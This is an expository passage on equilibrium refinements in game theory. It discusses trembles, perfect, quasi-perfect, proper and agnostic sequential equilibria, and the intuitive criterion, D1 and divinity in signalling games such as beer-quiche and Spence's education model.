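The proof uses the fact that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities define the equilibria. Sets defined this way vary continuously with the payoffs, except at a lower-dimensional set of payoffs. A sequential equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of games with trembles and slightly wrong payoffs. Where the equilibria vary continuously, correcting the payoffs barely changes them, so the sequential equilibrium is also a limit of equilibria of games with trembles and the right payoffs, which makes it perfect.

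However, the theorem holds only for "almost all payoffs", so it gives no guarantee for models that contain ties by design. The entrant that can buy equipment from either of two suppliers gets the same payoff from both, and a player who sends a free message gets the same payoff whatever the message contains.

### Mistakes in actions and mistakes in plans

Selten's trembles are independent across information sets, even when the same player moves at several of them. *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies* (Dilmé, 2025) uses a two-player game to show how much this independence matters. Player 1 can stop, which gives each player 2, or continue. Player 2 can then stop, which gives each player 1, or continue. If both continue, player 1 chooses between a payoff of 3 for each player and 0 for each. By backward induction, both players continue and get 3.

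Now suppose that player 1 trembles over whole plans. She adopts the plan "continue, then choose 0" by mistake with probability 1/n, and each other unintended plan with probability 1/n². If she intends to stop at once, player 2 gets to move only after a mistake, and the probability that player 1 will go on to choose 0 is

$$\frac{1/n}{1/n+1/n^2}=\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

Player 2's expected payoff from continuing is then 3/(n + 1), which is less than 1 when n exceeds 2. So player 2 would stop, and player 1 does better to stop at once. This remains true as n grows and the trembles vanish, yet the outcome is not subgame perfect.

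Dilmé interprets such trembles as a small probability that a player isn't rational, so someone who has made one strange move may make another. With Selten's independent trembles, a strange move is no evidence about how the player will move later. Perfect and sequential equilibrium imply subgame perfection only because they use independent trembles.

### Quasi-perfect equilibrium

In Selten's perfect equilibrium, players also allow for their own future mistakes. In an example by van Damme, player 1 decides whether she or player 2 will make a choice that gives both players either 1 or 0. If she expects to choose 0 by mistake with probability ε, and expects player 2 to do so with probability ε², she should hand over the choice. Handing over is therefore part of a perfect equilibrium. But it is a weakly dominated strategy, because keeping the choice and then choosing 1 is never worse and is better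 if player 2 chooses 0.

Van Damme proposed quasi-perfect equilibrium in 1984 to exclude this. At each information set, a player accounts for the other players' trembles but assumes she will carry out her own plan correctly. Player 1 then keeps the choice. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, quote the mathematician Jean-François Mertens, who thought the "quasi" concept "far superior to the original unqualified perfection itself".

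Blume and Meier point out that quasi-perfect equilibrium has the opposite fault. Suppose a single player can take a payoff of 1 now, or wait and then choose between 1 and 0. Quasi-perfection allows her to wait, because she ignores the risk of choosing wrongly later. Perfection requires her to take the 1 now. Blume and Meier suggest a compromise in which players consider their own future mistakes but treat them as infinitely less likely than other players' mistakes. This gives the sensible answer in both examples, and such an equilibrium exists in every finite game.

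No concept can refine both perfect and quasi-perfect equilibrium, because some games have no strategy profile that satisfies both. In Blume and Meier's example of such a game, at least one player uses a weakly dominated strategy in every perfect equilibrium. But these games also depend on ties. *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* (Pimienta and Shen, 2010) extends Blume and Zame's theorem to show that for almost all payoffs, the perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibria are the same.

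### Proper equilibrium and the cost of a mistake

None of these concepts limits how often a weak firm enters by mistake compared with a strong one. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, does limit trembles by their cost. Suppose every strategy has positive probability. The profile is ε-proper if, whenever strategy $s$ gives a player a lower expected payoff than $s'$,

$$P(s)\le \varepsilon\,P(s').$$

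A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper profiles as ε goes to zero. In these profiles, players may still make any mistake, but if one mistake lowers a player's payoff more than another, the player makes it far less often. Every finite game has a proper equilibrium.

In the entry game, the effect of properness depends on who makes the mistake. Suppose first that each type of entrant is a separate player, as in Selten's version of Harsanyi's model. Properness then limits each type's probability of entering relative to its own probability of staying out, but not relative to the other type's probability of entering. Suppose a strong entrant enters with probability ε/6 and a weak one with probability ε/2. For small ε, each probability is less than ε times that type's probability of staying out, as properness requires. The incumbent's belief is again 3/4, so the threat survives.

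Now suppose a single entrant chooses a plan for both types before it learns its strength. If the incumbent is almost certain to fight, properness ranks the four plans as follows.

| Entrant's plan | Expected payoff | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Both types out | 0 | about 1 |
| Only strong in | −0.5 | ε |
| Only weak in | −1 | ε² |
| Both types in | −1.5 | ε³ |

The two plans in which a weak firm enters can each have at most ε times the probability of "only strong in". After entry, the incumbent believes the entrant is weak with probability at most 2ε, so it should accommodate, which contradicts the assumption that it fights. The same limit on beliefs applies whenever the incumbent would fight with probability above 1/3, so properness removes every equilibrium in which both types stay out. An unexpected entrant is probably strong because the weak type loses 2 by entering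 mistakenly, while the strong type loses only 1.

This seems to be the right answer, but the argument for it is fragile because properness weights the loss from each type's mistake by the probability of that type. If only a quarter of entrants were weak, the weak type's mistake would reduce the plan's expected payoff by 1/4 × 2 = 0.5, and the strong type's would reduce it by 3/4 × 1 = 0.75. The strong type's mistake would then be rarer, so the incumbent would conclude that an unexpected entrant was weak because weak entrants are uncommon, and the threat would survive.

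The units of the payoffs matter in the same way. Dividing all the weak entrant's payoffs by four changes neither type's preferences, but it lowers the expected cost of the weak type's mistake from 1 to 0.25, below the strong type's 0.5. Comparing these costs makes sense if a single firm plans for both contingencies and cares about its average profit, but not if the types are different firms with no common scale of payoffs.

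### What trembles represent

Trembles would be a poor theory of human error, because real mistakes need not be independent and there is no reason to think they occur in whatever ratio a modeler finds convenient. Defenders of trembles usually reply that they are a mathematical device. Myerson and Reny (2020), in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games with Infinite Sets of Signals*, note that perturbations are not the same as mistakes, and cite Kreps and Wilson on the point.

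In Dilmé's 2022 paper, an outside observer uses the sizes of trembles to compare explanations of a surprise. Each action gets a likelihood of the form $x\varepsilon^y$, where ε is infinitely small. The observer multiplies the likelihoods along each path through the game tree, then adds the products, keeping only the largest terms. Dilmé proves that this method yields exactly the consistent beliefs. In the previous section's investment game, the likelihood that only B fails to invest is ε and the likelihood that both A and B fail is ε², so firm C keeps trusting A.

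This reply explains why the trembles can be so unrealistic, but it makes their independence harder to justify. Independence is natural for separate slips of the hand, but an observer who is only ranking explanations could have good reason to rank "both firms failed together" above "only B failed". The device also doesn't determine which likelihoods to choose, such as 3ε for a weak entrant and ε for a strong one.

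### Beliefs that fit no single account of the past

Kreps and Wilson claimed that consistent beliefs are always structurally consistent, meaning that a surprised player could replace the equilibrium with a single other hypothesis about her opponents' strategies and derive her beliefs from it by Bayes' rule. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed that this is false. They also found that even when such a hypothesis exists, it can contradict what the player expects to happen next.

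*Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (Milchtaich, 2026) gives an example in which chance decides whether three players move in the order 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1, and none of them learns which. Players 1 and 3 can each quit or proceed. In every Nash equilibrium both plan to quit, so player 2 never moves. They quit because of what player 2 would do if she did move, and her plan is optimal only if she assigns each order a probability between 1/3 and 2/3.

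Suppose player 2 gets to move and looks for a single hypothesis that explains it. To give both orders positive probability, she must suppose that players 1 and 3 each proceed with positive probability. One of them still has to move after her. That player can't tell whether he is first or last, so the same hypothesis implies that he may also proceed. But sequential rationality requires player 2 to assume that he will follow the equilibrium and quit.

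Trembles easily produce player 2's belief. If the two orders are equally likely and players 1 and 3 each proceed by mistake with probability ε, she assigns probability 1/2 to each order and expects the remaining player to quit with probability 1 − ε. The difficulty appears only in the limit as ε goes to 0, where no single strategy profile fits both the move already made and the move she expects next.

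Kreps and Ramey show that a weighted average of hypotheses solves the problem. Player 2 can assign some probability to player 1 having deviated and player 3 not, and the rest to the reverse. Every consistent belief can be interpreted this way. But in such an average the opponents' deviations are correlated, since one deviates exactly when the other doesn't. Kreps and Ramey remark that if we accept this correlation, other kinds may seem reasonable too, including some that consistency forbids. This strengthens the case for letting firm C suspect that A and B failed to invest for a common reason. It doesn't affect the entry game, where a single hypothesis, such as that strong firms enter a quarter of the time and weak firms three quarters, supports the incumbent's belief of 3/4.

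### Requiring optimality under every consistent belief

Sequential equilibrium requires an action off the path to be optimal, but the belief that makes it optimal only has to be possible. Milchtaich objects that modelers end up choosing beliefs much as they choose strategies, without having to justify the beliefs. If nobody ever enters, we can't defend the incumbent's belief about unexpected entrants the way we might defend an equilibrium, as a convention that everyone keeps to because everyone else does.

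Milchtaich's agnostic sequential equilibrium requires a player's plan at an off-path information set to be optimal under every belief derived from a minimal explanation of how play got there, rather than just under some belief. An explanation is a set of zero-probability actions that would be enough to reach the information set. It is minimal if removing any action from it would make the information set unreachable again. Each minimal explanation gives one belief.

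In the second version of the entry game, when both types plan to stay out, there are two such explanations. Either the strong type deviated, so μ = 0, or the weak type did, so μ = 1. Accommodating is strictly better in the first case and fighting in the second. No reply is optimal in both, so no equilibrium in which both types stay out is agnostic. The equilibrium in which both types enter is agnostic because the incumbent's information set is on path. Agnostic sequential equilibrium therefore selects the equilibrium with entry without comparing the types' trembles or payoffs.

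The definition doesn't mention trembles, but Milchtaich proves that a strategy profile is an agnostic sequential equilibrium if and only if it is sequentially rational under every consistent belief. This is because every consistent belief is a weighted average of the beliefs from the smallest explanations, and a plan that is optimal under each of those beliefs is also optimal under any weighted average of them.

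The drawback is that some games have no agnostic sequential equilibrium. Suppose that both types of entrant received a payoff of 1.5 from staying out. Neither would ever enter, whatever the incumbent planned. But the incumbent's strategy must still specify a reply to entry, and no reply is optimal under both beliefs. The game therefore has no agnostic sequential equilibrium, even though its outcome is obvious.

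Milchtaich's solution is to leave some actions unspecified. An agnostic sequential polyequilibrium is a set of strategy profiles. It may exclude a player's strategy only if some remaining strategy does at least as well at each of her information sets, against every profile in the set and under every belief from a smallest explanation. In the game just described, the set could contain both of the incumbent's replies but only one plan for the entrant, which is to stay out. The same set wouldn't be a polyequilibrium in the original game, because a strong or weak firm would gain by entering against an incumbent that accommodates. A polyequilibrium always exists, since the set of all strategy profiles is one, but no prediction follows from that set.

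Another of Milchtaich's examples shows how much this can narrow the predictions. A $1 bill is in a blue or a yellow box with equal probability. Player 1 knows which, and offers to sell the information to player 2, who may open only one box. Any price from $0 to $0.50 is possible in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. If the price is $0.20, for example, player 1 doesn't ask for more because player 2 would take any other price as a sign that the bill was in the blue box and open it without paying. In a polyequilibrium with a definite payoff for player 1, that payoff must be $0.50. Player 2 can't rule out paying $0.40, for example, because buying leaves $0.60, while opening either box without buying gives nothing if the bill is in the other, and tossing a coin gives only $0.50 on average.

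However, an incumbent may know more than this approach supposes. It knows the entrants' payoffs, which may make one explanation of entry more convincing than another, as Milchtaich accepts. Discarding unconvincing beliefs leaves fewer conditions for a plan to satisfy, so it can add agnostic equilibria, whereas it can only remove sequential ones.

### Games with infinitely many actions

Economists usually let firms choose any price or quantity in a range. The definition of sequential equilibrium then can't be applied, because it requires strategies that give every action positive probability, and no such strategy exists. At most ten actions can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. So only countably many actions can have positive probability, but an interval contains uncountably many.

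Replacing the interval with a fine grid and taking limits can fail, as an example from Myerson and Reny shows. In it, θ is 1 with probability 1/4 and 2 with probability 3/4. Player 1 picks a number x between 0 and 1 without seeing θ. Player 2 sees only x^θ, which is x or x², and guesses θ. Player 2 wants to guess correctly, and player 1 wants player 2 to guess 1.

On a grid, player 1 can pick the largest available number below 1, say 0.99. If player 2 sees 0.99, θ must be 1, because the square root of 0.99, about 0.995, is not on the grid. Player 1 therefore gets at least 1/4, and exactly 1/4 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, however fine the grid. In the original game, player 1 could pick that square root, and player 2 would see 0.99 when θ is 2, so seeing 0.99 doesn't reveal θ. Player 1 gets 0 in every Nash equilibrium of that game. The finite games' equilibrium payoffs don't approach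 0 because each grid has signals that reveal θ only because the grid leaves out other choices.

Myerson and Reny instead work with the infinite game directly. No single perturbation can give every action positive probability, but a suitable family of perturbations can give each action positive probability from some point on. Under each perturbation, every player's strategy must be within ε of optimal after every event that has positive probability.

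They also have to perturb chance moves. In another of their examples, player 2 sees a number between 0 and 1. Either chance drew it at random, or player 1 chose it, which would be a strictly dominated action. Any particular number has probability zero under the random draw, so if only player 1 trembles, a number has positive probability only when player 1 chose it. Player 2 would then conclude that player 1 chose the number, whatever it was. Perturbing the random draw as well avoids this absurd conclusion.

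The resulting strategy profiles are perfect conditional ε-equilibria. In finite games where every chance move has positive probability, their limits as ε goes to zero are exactly the sequential equilibria. In infinite games they are subgame perfect to within ε, and Myerson and Reny prove that they exist in a large class of games. But as ε goes to zero, the distribution over outcomes may have a limit even when the strategies do not. This can happen when later players coordinate by reacting to tiny differences in an earlier action, because those differences vanish in the limit. Perturbing chance can also create strange equilibria, for example by correlating two random draws that should be independent, so Myerson and Reny let the modeler restrict the perturbations.

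*Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck, 2026) attributes these problems to sudden jumps in information. In its simplest example, Ann picks a number a between 0 and 1 while Bob picks 0 or 1. Ann then sees the product of the two numbers and tries to guess Bob's choice, while Bob wants her to guess wrong. Ann loses a, plus 1 if she guesses wrong. The product reveals Bob's choice if a is positive but reveals nothing if a = 0. Ann wants a as small as possible without being zero, so she has no best choice, and the game doesn't even have a Nash equilibrium.

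They therefore study games in which small changes in actions cause only small changes in the probabilities of what others see. In practice, players observe continuous choices with some noise. For these games they define sequential equilibrium as a limit of strategies that reach every relevant set of situations with positive probability and become nearly optimal there. They prove that such equilibria exist and consist of actual strategies, and that in ordinary finite games the definition agrees with Kreps and Wilson's. The method does not provide limiting beliefs, though, so we can't judge an equilibrium by whether its beliefs are plausible. It also excludes games in which a player sees another's exact price or quantity, as in many economic models.

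Greinecker and colleagues apply the definition to two firms that choose how much to produce. The second firm sees the first firm's quantity with a small, bounded error. If the second firm saw the quantity exactly, the first would gain by committing to a large output. Giovanni Maggi showed in 1999 that with noise, the firms produce as if they had chosen simultaneously in every Nash equilibrium where neither randomizes, so the first firm loses its advantage.

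Some of these equilibria rely on unreasonable reactions to signals that the second firm never expects to see. Since the error is bounded, the first firm's output must be close to the signal. In a sequential equilibrium, the second firm must respond on that basis, even if the signal is a surprise. The first firm can therefore choose the large output and expect nearly the same response as it would get without noise. When the noise is small enough, every sequential equilibrium gives the first firm almost its full advantage, and at least one firm must randomize.

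## Signalling games and which type would gain from a deviation

In the second version of the entry game, sequential equilibrium lets the incumbent believe that an unexpected entrant is probably weak, although a weak entrant loses more in a fight than a strong one. The entry game is a signalling game, in which a sender who knows its type chooses an action, usually called a message or a signal, and a receiver who sees only the message replies. Economists use such games to study how job applicants choose how much education to get and how sellers choose how long a warranty to offer.

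*Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (Cho and Kreps, 1987) and *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games* (Banks and Sobel, 1987) proposed that the receiver should interpret an unexpected message by working out which types could gain from sending it.

### Why trembles do not restrict the receiver's beliefs

Suppose that type θ has prior probability $p(\theta)$ and that no type sends the message $m$ in equilibrium. Choose any belief μ that gives every type positive probability, and let type θ send $m$ by mistake with probability $\varepsilon\mu(\theta)/p(\theta)$. By Bayes' rule, the receiver's belief after $m$ is

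$$\frac{p(\theta)\,\varepsilon\mu(\theta)/p(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}p(\theta')\,\varepsilon\mu(\theta')/p(\theta')}=\mu(\theta)$$

for every small ε. To get a belief that gives some type probability zero, we make that type's mistakes much rarer, say of order ε². Every belief is therefore consistent in Kreps and Wilson's sense, and in a signalling game every weak PBE is a sequential equilibrium.

Sequential equilibrium still rules out replies that are bad for the receiver under every belief. But *Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994) points out that the receiver can often threaten "with beliefs" instead. If the receiver would assume that any unexpected message came from the worst type and reply accordingly, few types will want to send one. Such threats support many equilibria in most applications.

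### Beer and quiche

Cho and Kreps illustrate the problem with a game in which the sender is surly with probability 0.9 and a wimp with probability 0.1. The sender chooses beer or quiche for breakfast, and the receiver sees the choice and decides whether to challenge the sender to a duel. Surly senders prefer beer and wimps prefer quiche. The sender gets a payoff of 1 for having the preferred breakfast and another 2 for avoiding a duel.

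| Sender | Beer, no duel | Beer, duel | Quiche, no duel | Quiche, duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surly | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Wimp | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The receiver gets 1 for duelling with a wimp or for leaving a surly sender alone, and 0 otherwise. A duel is therefore optimal only if the sender is a wimp with probability at least 1/2.

The types can't separate in equilibrium. If only wimps had quiche, the receiver would duel after quiche, and a wimp would get 1 from quiche but 2 from beer. If only wimps had beer, they would get 0 from beer and 3 from quiche. But both types can pool on either breakfast:

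1. Both types have beer. The receiver still believes that the sender is a wimp with probability 0.1 and doesn't duel, so a surly sender gets 3 and a wimp gets 2. The receiver would duel after quiche, which keeps wimps from ordering it.
2. Both types have quiche. Again there is no duel, and now a surly sender gets 2 and a wimp gets 3. The receiver would duel after beer, which keeps surly senders from ordering it.

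In the quiche equilibrium, the receiver must believe that a beer drinker is a wimp with probability at least 1/2. Since there are nine surly senders for each wimp, wimps would have to order beer by mistake at least nine times as often as surly senders do, even though wimps prefer quiche.

### The intuitive criterion

Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion excludes this belief. Let $u^*(\theta)$ be type θ's payoff in the equilibrium we are testing, and let $T$ be the set of types. Let $BR(K,m)$ be the set of replies to $m$ that are optimal for the receiver under some belief that puts probability only on types in $K$. For each unsent message $m$, the test has two steps.

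First, find the types that could gain, or at least not lose, if the receiver reacted in the best way for them:

$$K(m)=\Big\{\theta:\ \max_{a\in BR(T,m)}u(\theta,m,a)\ \ge\ u^*(\theta)\Big\}.$$

Second, suppose that the receiver gives probability only to these types. The equilibrium fails if some type θ would then gain for certain:

$$\min_{a\in BR(K(m),m)}u(\theta,m,a)\ >\ u^*(\theta).$$

In the quiche equilibrium, a wimp gets 3 and could get at most 2 from beer, so the first step excludes wimps. A surly sender gets 2 and could get 3 from beer. The receiver should therefore conclude that a beer drinker is surly, and should not duel. A surly sender would then gain by choosing beer, so the quiche equilibrium fails.

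The beer equilibrium passes the test. A surly sender already gets 3 and could get at most 2 from quiche, so the receiver should conclude that anyone who chooses quiche is a wimp. The receiver then duels, so a wimp who switched to quiche would get 1 instead of 2.

Cho and Kreps motivate the test with an imaginary speech by a surly sender who orders beer: "You should believe I'm surly, because a wimp could only lose by doing this." The receiver can work out this argument from the payoffs without hearing the speech.

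The same reasoning does not remove the threat in the second version of the entry game. Both types get 0 by staying out and would get 1 by entering if the incumbent accommodated, so the first step excludes neither type. In the second step, the incumbent may still believe that the entrant is weak with probability 2/3 or more, and fight. A strong entrant cannot convince the incumbent with a speech, because a weak one could make the same speech and would gain if the incumbent believed it.

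### D1

Both types of entrant could gain from entering, but the strong type would enter under a wider range of expectations. If each expects the incumbent to accommodate with probability r, the strong type gains by entering when r is above 1/2, but the weak type only when r is above 2/3. The strong type therefore strictly gains from entering whenever the weak type would gain or break even.

Cho and Kreps's D1 criterion turns this comparison into a restriction on beliefs. Let $D(\theta,m)$ be the set of the receiver's possible best replies, including randomized ones, that would make type θ strictly better off than in equilibrium. Let $D^0(\theta,m)$ be the set that would leave it exactly as well off. The receiver must give type θ probability zero after $m$ if there is another type θ′ such that

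$$D(\theta,m)\cup D^0(\theta,m)\ \subseteq\ D(\theta',m),$$

and $D(\theta',m)$ isn't empty. In the entry game, every value of r is a best reply for the incumbent under some belief, because it is indifferent when the entrant is weak with probability 2/3. For the weak type, the set on the left consists of all r from 2/3 to 1. For the strong type, the set on the right consists of all r above 1/2. The first set lies inside the second, so the incumbent must conclude that an unexpected entrant is strong. It then accommodates, and a strong entrant gets 1 instead of 0. D1 therefore removes every equilibrium in which both types stay out, leaving only the one in which both enter and the incumbent accommodates.

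Proper equilibrium gave the same answer only for some units of payoff and some proportions of weak entrants. D1's answer depends on neither. Dividing all the weak entrant's payoffs by four leaves that entrant's threshold at 2/3, and the prior probabilities don't appear in the D1 condition.

However, D1 can require extreme beliefs even when the types differ very little. If a weak entrant lost 1.01 in a fight instead of 2, it would be willing to enter when r was at least 1.01/2.01, or about 0.5025. The two types would then be almost equally willing to enter, but D1 would still require the incumbent to be certain that the entrant was strong.

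### Divinity and universal divinity

Banks and Sobel's divinity is milder. If θ′ would strictly gain whenever θ would be willing to deviate, the receiver need not exclude θ, but must not raise its probability relative to that of θ′:

$$\frac{\mu(\theta\mid m)}{\mu(\theta'\mid m)}\ \le\ \frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta')}.$$

Under divinity, as under the intuitive criterion, types that could not gain from the deviation get probability zero. In the entry game, half of all entrants are weak, so after an unexpected entry the incumbent can assign a probability of at most 1/2 to the entrant being weak. That is below the 2/3 threshold for fighting, so the incumbent accommodates, and divinity is enough to remove the threat.

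If 99% of entrants were weak, divinity and D1 would disagree. Divinity would allow the incumbent to believe with probability 0.99 that an unexpected entrant is weak, so the equilibrium in which both types stay out would survive. D1 would still require the incumbent to attribute an unexpected entry to the 1% who are strong.

Sobel, Stole and Zapater (1990), in *Fixed-Equilibrium Rationalizability in Signaling Games*, explain the difference between the intuitive criterion and divinity by whether the sender's types all expect the same reply. They replace the equilibrium with a sure payoff for each type, equal to its equilibrium payoff, and then repeatedly delete strategies that are never a best reply to those that remain. If the types are separate players who may expect different replies, this procedure is equivalent to a repeated version of the intuitive criterion. If the sender is one player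 whose types all expect the same reply, the procedure is stricter, and applying it to one unsent message at a time is equivalent to a variant of divinity.

In the entry game, if the two types can expect different responses, a weak firm might enter because it expects accommodation, while a strong firm stays out because it expects a fight. The incumbent could then reasonably think that only weak firms enter. If both types expect the same r, the strong type enters whenever the weak type does.

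Universal divinity is stricter than D1 because the keener type may vary with the receiver's reply. In the form given by Cho and Sobel (1990), in *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games*, the receiver must exclude θ if

$$D(\theta,m)\cup D^0(\theta,m)\ \subseteq\ \bigcup_{\theta'\ne\theta}D(\theta',m).$$

An example in *Lecture 3* (Wolitzky, 2024) shows what this adds. A firm of high, medium or low quality decides whether to hire a worker, who then chooses high, medium or low effort without knowing the firm's quality. The worker wants effort to match quality. A firm that doesn't hire gets 0, and a firm that hires gets the following payoffs.

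| Firm's quality | High effort | Medium effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | 1 | −2 |
| Medium | 8 | 6 | −4 |
| Low | 4 | 1 | −1 |

In one equilibrium no firm hires, because the worker would assume that any firm that hired was of low quality and would respond with low effort. If the worker chose medium or low effort with equal probability, a low-quality firm would be indifferent about hiring, a medium-quality firm would gain 1 and a high-quality firm would lose 0.5. If the worker chose high effort with probability 1/5 and low effort otherwise, the low-quality firm would again be indifferent, but the high-quality firm would gain 1.6 and the medium-quality firm would lose 1.6. Whenever the low type is willing to hire, at least one of the better types gains, but it isn't always the same one. D1 requires a single type that always gains, so it doesn't exclude the low type. Universal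 divinity allows the type that gains to vary with the worker's response, so it does exclude the low type. The worker then never makes a low effort, and every firm wants to hire.

Cho and Sobel prove that D1 and universal divinity coincide in monotonic signalling games, where all types rank the receiver's replies, including randomized ones, in the same way. The entry game is monotonic because both types want the probability of accommodation to be as high as possible. The hiring game isn't, since the firms rank some randomized efforts differently.

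These tests examine each unsent message separately. But a type that could gain from one unsent message might gain more from another, which gives the receiver less reason to expect the first message from that type. *The epistemic spirit of divinity* (2022) develops a weaker version of divinity that takes this into account and gives an economic example where it matters.

In finite signalling games, Kohlberg and Mertens's strategic stability is stricter than these tests. For almost all payoffs, a stable outcome exists and every stable outcome passes all the tests, so at least one equilibrium does too.

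### Education as a signal

The most influential application is Michael Spence's 1973 model of education. In a simple version, low-ability workers produce 1 and high-ability workers produce 2. Each worker knows their own ability and chooses an amount of education e, which costs a low-ability worker e and a high-ability worker e/2. Education does not affect what a worker produces. Firms see a worker's education but not their ability, and competition makes firms pay the worker's expected productivity. Let p be the proportion of low-ability workers.

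In a separating equilibrium, low-ability workers get no education and a wage of 1. High-ability workers choose some positive level of education e and get a wage of 2. Low-ability workers must not want to imitate them, so 2 − e is at most 1 and e is at least 1. High-ability workers must not prefer the wage of 1 without education, so 2 − e/2 is at least 1 and e is at most 2. Any level from 1 to 2 works if firms assume that workers with any other level have low ability.

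There are also pooling equilibria, in which everyone chooses the same level and gets a wage of 2 − p. The same pessimistic belief supports any common level from 0 to 1 − p.

The intuitive criterion leaves only the least-cost separating equilibrium, also known as the Riley outcome after John Riley, in which high-ability workers choose an education level of 1. Their payoff is 1.5, and low-ability workers get 1. Suppose that high-ability workers instead choose 1.5 in a separating equilibrium, and consider a worker who deviates to 1.1. A low-ability worker could get at most 2 − 1.1 = 0.9 by doing this, less than the 1 they get in equilibrium, so firms should conclude that the worker has high ability and pay 2. A high-ability worker therefore gains by deviating. The same argument removes every separating equilibrium in which high-ability workers choose more than 1.

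Suppose that only 1% of workers have low ability and that all workers pool on no education, so the wage is 1.99. A low-ability worker who deviated to an education of 0.015 would get at most 1.985, while a high-ability worker would get 2 − 0.0075 = 1.9925 if firms recognized their ability. Only the high-ability worker could gain, so firms should pay 2 to anyone with this much education, and the pooling equilibrium fails. A similar deviation breaks every other pooling equilibrium.

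Everybody would get 1.99 if nobody got any education, but the criterion selects an equilibrium in which 99% of workers get 1.5 and the rest get 1. The proportion of low-ability workers makes no difference as long as it is positive. If it were zero, high-ability workers would need no education and would get 2. Kreps and Sobel call this perhaps the least appealing aspect of such results. In their used-car example, owners of good cars must offer long warranties to distinguish them from bad ones, even if only 1% of cars are bad.

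The waste can be even larger. In an example from *Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test* (Cai, Riley and Ye, 2006), one consultant in 100 produces 100 and the others produce 200, but signalling costs the better consultants only slightly less than the worse ones. To separate themselves, the better consultants must spend almost 100 on the signal, which leaves them with little more than 100. Without signalling, everyone would get 199.

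The intuitive criterion is much weaker with more than two levels of ability. Suppose that workers produce 1, 2 or 3. For firms to rule out the lowest type, an education level must be too costly for that type even at a wage of 3. But a middle type who chooses that level can count on a wage of only 2, which may not cover the extra cost.

A limit on education can have a similar effect with two types. *Signalling in a Dynamic Labour Market* (Noldeke and van Damme, 1990) analyzes such a limit. For example, suppose that half of workers have high ability, nobody can get more than 0.9 of education, and everyone chooses 0.45. The wage is 1.5, so a low-ability worker gets 1.05. Only an education above 0.95 would be sure to make that worker worse off, and the limit rules this out.

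D1 still rules out this equilibrium. To choose an education of 0.46, a low-ability worker would need a wage of 1.51 and a high-ability worker only 1.505, so D1 requires firms to attribute that level to high ability. In the only outcome that satisfies D1, high-ability workers and one in nine low-ability workers choose the maximum education of 0.9, and the remaining low-ability workers get none.

Cho and Kreps showed that D1 selects the least-cost separating outcome in Spence's model for any number of types when education has no upper limit. In *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, Eső and Schummer (2008) reach the same selection in monotonic games by considering deviations that only one set of types could have made, because exactly those types gain whatever the receiver believes about which of them deviated. Only the least-cost separating outcome is immune to such deviations. This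 supports D1's selection, but the case with few low-ability workers remains awkward.

### The Stiglitz critique

Cho and Kreps reported in their own paper an objection by the economist Joseph Stiglitz that if firms can predict which workers would deviate, they should also learn something from those who don't.

In the earlier case with 1% low-ability workers, a high-ability worker will, according to the intuitive criterion, choose an education of 0.015 and get a wage of 2. Firms should then conclude that a worker without education has low ability, and pay that worker 1 instead of 1.99. Low-ability workers would now do better to choose 0.015 as well, since they would get 1.985 after the cost of education. But if everyone chooses 0.015, firms learn nothing from it and the wage is 1.99. After the cost of education, a high-ability worker gets only 1.9825, less than the 1.99 they would get if no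 one chose education, and so has no reason to deviate.

*Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) traces the problem to changing one belief while holding another fixed. Firms revise what they think of workers with an education of 0.015 but still think that 99% of workers with none are high ability, and these beliefs can't both be right.

The critique is weaker in the other two games. In the quiche equilibrium, suppose that surly senders switch to beer. Quiche then identifies a wimp and leads to a duel, so a wimp gets 1 from quiche and 2 from beer, and also switches. Now everyone has beer, the receiver believes that the sender is a wimp with probability 0.1, and there is still no duel. Surly senders still gain from their deviation, and the reasoning ends at the beer equilibrium.

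In the second version of the entry game, suppose strong firms enter and the incumbent accommodates. Weak firms follow, and the probability that an entrant is weak returns to 1/2. The incumbent still accommodates, so the reasoning ends at the equilibrium in which both types enter. But if 99% of entrants were weak, the incumbent would fight once weak firms followed, and strong firms would regret entering. The argument for D1 here is therefore convincing only if the incumbent would accommodate after both types had responded.

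Wolitzky's version of the critique is that if players can make speeches about their deviations, the speeches and the inferences from them should be part of the game. One alternative is to change the game so that no message has probability zero, for example by adding noise to the messages the receiver observes. Another, which Tommaso Denti proposed in 2021, is to make observing the messages reduce the receiver's payoff.

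In the beer-quiche game, Denti's approach removes the quiche equilibrium without any speech. If nobody ever has beer, the receiver can save money by not checking for it, and so can't threaten to duel after seeing it. Surly senders therefore have beer. If observation is expensive, the receiver never looks and wimps have quiche. If it is cheap, just enough wimps have quiche to make looking worthwhile. As the cost goes to zero, so does the proportion of wimps who have quiche, leaving the beer equilibrium. Wolitzky notes that in other games this approach and the intuitive criterion can make different predictions.

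### Equilibrium payoffs as a benchmark

All the tests so far compare what the sender could get by deviating with what he would get in equilibrium. A wimp has no reason to order beer, but only because he is sure to get 3 from quiche. If surly senders are about to abandon the quiche equilibrium, he can no longer count on that 3. Kreps and Sobel report the common criticism that players can't take an equilibrium's payoffs for granted if the equilibrium itself is suspect.

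Sobel and colleagues make this assumption explicit by replacing the equilibrium with a sure payoff. They acknowledge having no formal justification for treating reached and unreached information sets so differently, but suggest that players who have learned from experience may know what usually happens much better than what would follow a deviation. A sender might then reasonably compare a familiar payoff with a guess. This defence suits a long-established convention better than a game that people play once after thinking it through.

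### Beliefs about groups of types

Grossman and Perry, in *Perfect sequential equilibrium*, proposed in 1986 that the receiver should look for a group of types that could have deviated together. Suppose that the receiver sees an unsent message $m$, believes that it came from some type in a group $K$, and keeps the prior proportions within the group. Let $a(K,m)$ be the best reply to that belief. In its simplest form, the explanation is credible if exactly the types in $K$ gain from this reply:

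$$K=\{\theta:\ u(\theta,m,a(K,m))>u^*(\theta)\}.$$

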